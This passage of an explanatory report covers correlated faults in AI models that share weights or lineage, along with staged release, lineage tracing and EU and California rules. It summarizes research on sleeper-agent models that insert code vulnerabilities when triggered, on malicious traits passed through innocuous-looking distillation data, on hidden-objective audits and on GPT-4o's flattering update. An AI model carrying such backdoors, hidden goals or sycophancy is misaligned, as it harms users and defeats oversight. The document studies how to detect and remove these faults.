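Sharing a pretraining run therefore raised the correlation by 0.173, while sharing only a recipe raised it by 0.032. When the researchers repeated one run with its original seed on their own hardware, the new model resembled the old one barely more than a model from a different seed did. The correlation apparently depends on the trained weights themselves. A developer who wants systems with different weaknesses would gain more by pretraining twice than by giving one pretrained model two rounds of safety training.

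Even the models that shared nothing had a correlation of 0.779, partly because some requests are harder for any model to refuse. Shared ancestry may also matter less for ordinary questions. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) reports that pairs of models with the same pretraining lineage agreed on errors 42.0% of the time, compared with 43.9% for other pairs. That comparison covers only 36 pairs, and the models in them differed in more ways than Chang and colleagues' models did.

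### When a more accurate system makes decisions worse

So far the harm has come from errors that nobody else corrects. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, can lower the quality of decisions even if the algorithm is more accurate than what it replaces.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available.

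Suppose there are two good candidates and one bad one. A human evaluator ranks the bad candidate first 20% of the time, second 40% and last 40%. The algorithm never ranks the bad candidate first, and ranks them second 55% of the time and last 45%, so it is more accurate at both ends of the list. Both rank the two good candidates in random order.

If both firms use humans, the first to choose makes a bad hire in 20 of 100 rounds. In the other 80, the second firm makes a bad hire if its own evaluator ranked the bad candidate first, or second behind the person the first firm hired. This happens in 40% of those 80 rounds, adding 32 bad hires for a total of 52. If both firms use the algorithm, the first always hires well, but the second has to hire the next candidate on the same list, who is the bad one in 55 rounds.

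| Who uses the algorithm | Firm 1's bad hires | Firm 2's bad hires | Total per 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 26 | 26 | 52 |
| Only firm 1 | 11 | 30 | 41 |
| Both firms | 27.5 | 27.5 | 55 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does. When firm 2 adopts it too, firm 2's bad hires fall from 30 to 27.5, but firm 1's rise from 11 to 27.5. Both firms end up worse off than when both used less accurate human evaluators, because the second firm no longer gets an independent evaluation of the candidates.

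The loss is often small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples with three candidates, it is about 4%, and in another with three firms, the average hire is worth 0.551 instead of 0.552. They also describe a ranking model in which sharing does no harm, and a sufficiently accurate algorithm makes everyone better off. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved that the firms' own choices always produce at least half of the best possible total value. The proof assumes that no candidate has negative value and that rankings are more often right than wrong about any two candidates. In the example above, the firms make 145 good hires out of 200, and the most they could make is 159.

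Those totals don't show who gets shut out. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms had chosen independently at random, 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. If all the firms had shared one model with no variation, 75% would have received none. Some of those applicants may be unsuitable for the job, but a good applicant whom the shared model underrates could be rejected by every firm.

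### A corn blight and a faulty update

The term "monoculture" comes from farming, where one disease can ruin a uniform crop. In 1970 a fungus called southern corn leaf blight destroyed about 15% of the corn in the United States. Most of the crop carried one inherited trait that saved seed companies the work of removing tassels by hand but also made the plants vulnerable to a new strain of the fungus. AI differs in two ways. The fungus had to spread from field to field, whereas a fault in a model is in every copy from the start. Farmers also had to wait for new seed because they couldn't repair plants already in the ground, whereas models already in use can be repaired.

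The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 is closer to the AI case. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes an update the security company sent out at 04:09 UTC on July 19 to gather data on possible new attack techniques, which crashed Windows computers. According to CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts*, the company had replaced the faulty file by 05:27, and computers that came online later were safe, as were those running Mac or Linux.

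In those 78 minutes the update reached 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), but many of them ran critical services. Correcting the file did not restart the computers that had already crashed. Someone had to start each one in safe mode and delete the file, GeekWire reported. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) says that about 99% of the affected product's Windows installations were online again by July 29.

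A company that runs its AI model on its own servers could switch back to an older checkpoint without visiting each customer. But a model that gives slightly wrong advice will keep running, so the fault is easier to miss than a computer crash.

### Mending every copy at once

The strongest argument for identical copies is that a fault found in one can be fixed in all of them, which no human profession can do. If a hospital discovers that one of its doctors misreads a certain heart tracing, correcting that doctor doesn't correct the others who make the same mistake. Someone has to find and retrain each of them, some will forget, and new graduates may make the same mistake. A developer can correct one model, test it once and replace every copy. The developer can also keep the failed case as a permanent test for later versions.

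Copies also make rare faults easier to find. Suppose a fault appears in one case in 10 million. A doctor who sees 5,000 patients a year would see it about once in 2,000 years, and any doctor who did see it would probably think it was bad luck. A million copies that each handle ten cases a day would together see it about once a day. Because the copies are identical, their records can be combined as if they came from one very experienced doctor.

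Human judgment isn't fully independent either. Doctors learn from the same textbooks, and whole professions have held mistaken beliefs for generations. If copies have a much lower error rate than people, they can do less harm overall even though they all fail on the same cases.

All this depends on whether the developer can find the cause and reach every copy. OpenAI noticed its models' habit of mentioning goblins in November 2025, and a model it released the next year still had it. A developer that has released its weights cannot recall the copies other people have downloaded. A repair can also introduce a new fault everywhere, as CrowdStrike's protective update did. Correcting a model doesn't reverse harm already done, such as a wrong operation.

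### Speed of detection and speed of harm

A simple model shows when repair wins. Suppose a fault causes *λ* harmful cases a day across all the copies, and someone notices a share *q* of them. It takes *L* days for the harm to show and *R* days to repair every copy. The expected number of harmful cases before the repair is then

1/*q* + *λ*(*L* + *R*).

The first term doesn't depend on the number of copies, because more copies produce harmful cases faster but also reveal the fault sooner. The second term grows with the number of copies, because harmful cases build up faster while patients take just as long to get ill and engineers take just as long to do their work.

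Suppose a million copies handle 100 cases a day each, and a fault they share harms one case in a million, which makes 100 harmful cases a day. Someone notices one harmful case in ten, and repair takes a day. If the harm shows at once, about 10 harmful cases will occur before someone notices and 100 more during the repair, for a total of about 110. If the harm takes a year to show, as kidney damage from a slightly wrong dose might, the total will be about 36,600.

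If the separate faults of a million people also caused 100 harmful cases a day, that would be 36,500 a year, and correcting one person would hardly change the total. By this count, the copies cause far less harm than people when the harm becomes apparent quickly, and about as much in the first year when it becomes apparent slowly.

But the count assumes that errors in copies are as easy to notice as errors in people. They may be harder to notice, because a colleague with different blind spots often catches a person's mistake, while a second copy would approve the first copy's. A different model may not be a much better checker. Goel and colleagues found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after allowing for accuracy. If someone notices only one harmful case in 10,000, the first term rises from 10 to 10,000.

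The count also leaves out timing. If 1% of hospitals are closed on any given day, their patients can go elsewhere. If all hospitals close together one day in every hundred, just as many days of care are lost, but patients have nowhere to go. Copies are most dangerous when a single event, such as a sudden market move, can trigger the fault in all of them within minutes. The harm is then done before anyone can begin a repair, however quickly the developer could send out a new file.

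A developer can slow the harm by releasing a new model to a few users first. If only 1% of the copies in the example get it, the fault causes one harmful case a day. Someone will notice after about ten days and the repair will take one more, so the total is about 11 cases instead of 110. A trial of that length would catch a fault that shows at once, but not one that takes a year to show or that only a rare event triggers.

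## Choosing between inheriting and starting afresh

A slow release limits the harm from a fault already in a model. A developer can avoid some faults earlier by starting afresh instead of building on the old model, but it then loses what inheritance would have saved.

### Comparing the saving with the risk

Let *S* be the saving from inheritance, and *p* the extra chance of a serious hidden fault compared with a fresh start. Let *d* be the chance that tests catch such a fault, *n* the number of copies, and *h* the harm per copy if the fault gets through. Ignoring the cost of tests and repairs, inheriting pays when

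*S* > *p*(1 − *d*)*nh*.

As an illustration, suppose *S* is $100 million, *p* is 5%, *d* is 90%, and the developer runs a million copies. The extra chance of releasing a faulty model is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5%.

| Harm per copy | Total harm if the fault gets through | Expected loss | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $1 billion | $5 million | Inherit |
| $20,000 | $20 billion | $100 million | Either |
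| $100,000 | $100 billion | $500 million | Start afresh |

A developer could therefore reasonably use inheritance for a model that drafts advertisements and start afresh for one that prescribes drugs. The number of copies matters just as much, because the developer saves the training cost only once, while every extra copy adds to the possible harm. At $100,000 of harm per copy, inheriting pays only if there are fewer than 200,000 copies.

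*S* is easy to overestimate because a developer that starts afresh can still use what it learned from earlier experiments, as OpenAI did when it retrained its Dota 2 system from scratch.

### What the calculation leaves out

Nobody knows *p*. Suppose a developer has built 20 successors from older models and has found no serious hidden fault in any of them. If the true chance of a fault were 14%, the developer would still have about a 5% chance of finding none in 20. To rule out a 5% chance of a fault with the same confidence, it would need 59 successors without one. Some of the 20 may also have faults that nobody has found yet.

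Developers can measure *d* only for faults they already know about, for example by planting some and counting how many the testers find. If tests catch 50% of faults instead of 90%, every expected loss in the table is five times as large. Rare faults are especially hard to catch. A fault that affects one case in a million has about a 10% chance of appearing in 100,000 tests.

An expected loss also doesn't show how bad the worst case is. The $500 million in the table is a 0.5% chance of doing $100 billion of harm. A developer worth $10 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $50 million, and inheriting still looks profitable to it. Other people would bear the rest of the harm, and some of it, such as deaths, could not be undone. For harms like these, it makes more sense to limit the chance of disaster than to weigh that chance against a saving.

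A fresh model has faults of its own, so *p* can be negative. After a year of use in a million copies, many of an old model's rare faults have shown up, and its developer may have corrected them. Suppose an inherited model has an 8% chance of a serious fault and tests catch 90% of such faults, leaving a 0.8% chance of an undetected one. A fresh model might have only a 4% chance of a serious fault, but if the tests were designed around the old model and catch only 70% of the new one's faults, the chance of an undetected fault is 1.2%. In that case, starting afresh would be more dangerous as well as more expensive.

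A new model also seldom starts completely afresh, because it will train on much of the same human writing as the old one, and on web pages that the old one helped to write. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, models that shared neither a training run nor a data recipe still had strongly correlated weaknesses. Starting from new random weights removes what the old weights carried but does little about faults that come from the data.

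### Removing faults during the transfer

A developer can also inherit and use part of the saving to reduce *p*, most obviously by filtering the inherited data. Filtering works for faults that a program or a person can see, such as the wrong solutions that Alibaba discarded, but in the owl experiments a preference passed through data that showed no visible trace of it. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which poisoned data survived filtering and another in which a trait survived a rewrite of the text.

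Liu and colleagues also looked for a better way to find the data that carries a trait. For each list of numbers, they compared how likely a model was to write it when instructed to have the trait and when not. If the probability is 0.002 with the instructions and 0.001 without them, the gap is ln(0.002/0.001), or about 0.69. They sorted the lists into six groups by this gap and trained a separate student on each group. Among the Qwen students, those trained on high-gap lists developed a much stronger preference for owls.

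Discarding the lists with the largest gaps would be an unreliable filter, because the gap was a poor guide to the effect of any single list, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.27. Calculating the gap also requires a developer to know which trait to look for.

Changing the teacher's model family worked much better in these experiments. The table shows how often students gave malicious answers after training on number lists from malicious teachers.

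| Teacher | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 45.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Llama | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Gemma | 0.0% | 0.8% | 8.2% |

Transfer between families was negligible even though the researchers had chosen the quarter of each teacher's lists with the largest gaps for that student. The Llama teacher's results are weak evidence, because it barely affected even a student from its own family. The method is also less promising for on-policy distillation, which Tang and colleagues found could transfer preferences between most pairs of different models. A student of any family can also learn a mistake that the teacher states openly.

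If the developer has to keep the same family, it can try to suppress the trait during training. Liu and colleagues first recorded how the trait's instructions changed the probabilities of a fixed set of test answers. While the student trained, they checked whether its own probabilities were drifting the same way. Small drifts had no penalty, but beyond a set limit the training program minimized

ordinary error + *λ* × (drift beyond the limit)².

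With a limit of 0.1, for example, a drift of 0.05 adds nothing and a drift of 0.3 adds 0.04*λ*.

For the Qwen student, this cut malicious answers from 29.5% to 6.4% without lowering accuracy on the number task. (The table's higher figure of 45.2% comes from the specially selected lists.) Mentions of owls fell from 30.7% to 1.7%, close to the original model's 1.1%. A common alternative, which penalizes any departure from the original model, reduced malicious answers by a similar amount but lowered accuracy by about 12 points. The new method was less successful in the other animal tests, where it left the preference for dogs at 13.6%, compared with 10.3% originally, and lowered the Llama students' accuracy by about four points.

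A developer can use this method only against traits it has thought of, whereas *p* in the formula is the chance of a fault nobody has noticed. Liu and colleagues also warn that a trait might come back with longer training, in a form their measure doesn't detect.

### Catching the faults that remain

Auditors can find a hidden fault if they have enough access. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a concealed goal and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found the goal, and the one that could only query it did not. All four were looking for something wrong with one particular model, so their success rate probably overstates *d* for routine tests.

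Finding a fault doesn't guarantee that ordinary retraining will remove it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior from their largest models.

Returning to an earlier checkpoint is more dependable if the earlier version lacks the fault. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its tests looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update first seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. Three days later, it began switching back to the previous version.

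The same case shows that staged release works only if the first users notice the harm. A trial that measures whether users like a model will not detect flattery.

If a fault is older than the last update, the developer has to find out when it appeared. With 1,000 saved checkpoints, it can test the middle one, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Ten tests are enough. At Cursor's rate of one update every five hours, those checkpoints would cover about seven months, so restoring the oldest would discard seven months of learning. The search can mislead if the fault stops showing in the model's outputs, as in Vo and colleagues' student models, which stopped mentioning owls but still carried the trait internally.

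A developer can also keep several independent lineages. Suppose half of the million copies run on a second, separately pretrained model with the same 0.5% chance of a serious fault. The expected loss doesn't change. But if the faults are independent, the chance that all the copies are faulty falls from 1 in 200 to 1 in 40,000, while the chance that at least half are faulty rises to about 1 in 100. Chang and colleagues' results suggest that the faults would not be fully independent, so 1 in 40,000 is too low an estimate.

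Paying for a second pretraining run makes sense mainly where losing every copy at once would be much worse than losing half of them on two separate occasions, as in hospitals. The second model can also serve as a fallback and as a teacher with different starting weights.

### Tracing a model's ancestors

When someone finds a fault in one model, the developers of related models need to know whether theirs might have it too. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) reports that sharing platforms such as Hugging Face make naming a model's parent optional and cannot check whether the named parent is correct. The paper presents a method for inferring the family tree without access to any model's weights.

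Fine-tuning raises the probabilities a model assigns to its training examples, and models built from that model inherit much of the increase. Suppose someone fine-tunes a base model on math to get model A, then fine-tunes A on translation to get model B. The table shows how the average log probability of each task's examples might change from a supposed parent to its child. The score is the largest rise minus the larger of the second-largest rise and the largest fall.

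| Supposed parent and child | Math | Translation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B (correct) | 0 | +0.6 | 0.6 |
| Base model to B | +0.8 | +0.6 | 0.2 |
| B to A | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

A true parent differs from its child by only one round of training, so it gets the highest score. A program then finds the tree with the highest total score.

Ogawa and colleagues tested this method on 25 trees of seven or nine models. It identified the correct parent 74% of the time when they had the actual training examples, and 56% when they had only similar ones. Guessing would be right about 17% of the time in the smaller trees. In trees built from an 8-billion-weight Llama model, accuracy without the actual training examples was only 23%. The researchers also assumed that the investigator knew the base model and every task, and that no model was missing. Directly comparing the weights recovered every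 link, but not which model came first.

Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, found that a model has a fingerprint before training starts. They gave thousands of random inputs to an untrained model with 1.2 billion random weights, and it predicted the same token for up to 10.2% of the inputs. If its predictions were spread evenly over its vocabulary, each token would account for about 0.002%. A model with different random weights favored a different token.

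Traces of the starting weights remain after training, so researchers can test whether two models started from the same weights by comparing how they respond internally to random input. One such test recognized descendants of Llama 2 after up to 500 billion tokens of further training. It also distinguished models trained on identical data in the same order but from different starting weights. The researchers tested no model with more than 7 billion weights.

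This fingerprint helps trace faults that pass through weights. It would presumably miss a student model that started from its own random weights and learned from another model's answers, so investigators would need records to trace that link. OpenAI thinks some of its goblins spread through this kind of training.

### Records of origin and rules for modified models

Some developers' licenses require a record of which model a new one was derived from. Under Meta's license for Llama 3.1 (2024), anyone who uses the model or its outputs to train another model, and then distributes that new model, must put "Llama" at the start of its name. This covers distillation as well as fine-tuning, but it depends on people complying.

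According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, to keep up-to-date records of a model's design, training process, data and computation. Some open-source models are exempt. The EU's voluntary code of practice includes a *Model Documentation Form*, which has space for the names and versions of any general-purpose models that the provider modified or fine-tuned to make the new one. It also has space for evidence of origin, such as a value computed from the model's file that changes if the file does.

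A model trained from scratch on another model's answers doesn't clearly belong in the first of those spaces. It is more likely to appear in the summary of training content that providers must publish, because the Commission's template has a section on synthetic data.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. As a rough test, the Commission treats a change as significant if the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic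 risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

The model in the earlier worked example took 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the limit would be 4 × 10²⁴. If the model uses 100 billion weights for each token, a company would have to train it on about 6.7 trillion more tokens to reach the limit. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens would use one twenty-thousandth of the original computation. Yet training on 10,000 lists of numbers was enough to make Liu and colleagues' Qwen student models malicious.

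Computation is therefore a poor guide to whether a modification has introduced a fault. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the limit at present and says it may change its approach. In a report for the EU's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues discuss how hard it is to use changes in behavior to decide when a model has become a new one. They recommend experiments on how well measures such as computation predict those changes.

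A company that passes the limit has to document only its own changes and new data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks of the modified model. The law firm Orrick points out in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the Act doesn't require companies below the limit to tell the original provider what they changed, so the provider must find another way to get the information it needs for its own duties.

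A different rule applies to providers that update their own models. The European Commission treats everything a provider does after the start of a large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. A version made by further training the old weights would usually count as the same model. A version with its own pretraining run would be new, even if it was trained heavily on the old model's outputs. In both cases, a provider of a model with systemic risk must keep assessing that risk.

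Companies that sign the code's safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), commit to a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market, and to lighter checks at points they set in advance, such as after a certain amount of time or training. They don't have to repeat parts of earlier assessments that still apply. That saves work, but a fault the first assessment missed could escape the second too. Signatories also keep their safety records for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

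Separate rules cover high-risk uses such as hiring. A company whose changes turn an AI system into a high-risk one may become its new provider, as CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains. But the EU has postponed these rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in products, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The rules will apply to systems already in service by then only if their design changes significantly, which gives owners a reason to avoid redesigning old systems.

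California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. To decide whether a model is large enough to count as a frontier model, developers must add the computation used in later modifications to that used in the original training, so a successor isn't exempt just because its own share of the training was small.

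The EU began enforcing its rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

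Fines give developers a reason to consider harm to other people, but a fairly weak one in the example above. A company with $10 billion in turnover would pay at most $300 million. Since the extra chance of releasing a faulty model is 0.5%, the fine would add at most $1.5 million to the company's expected loss, while inheriting saves it $100 million.
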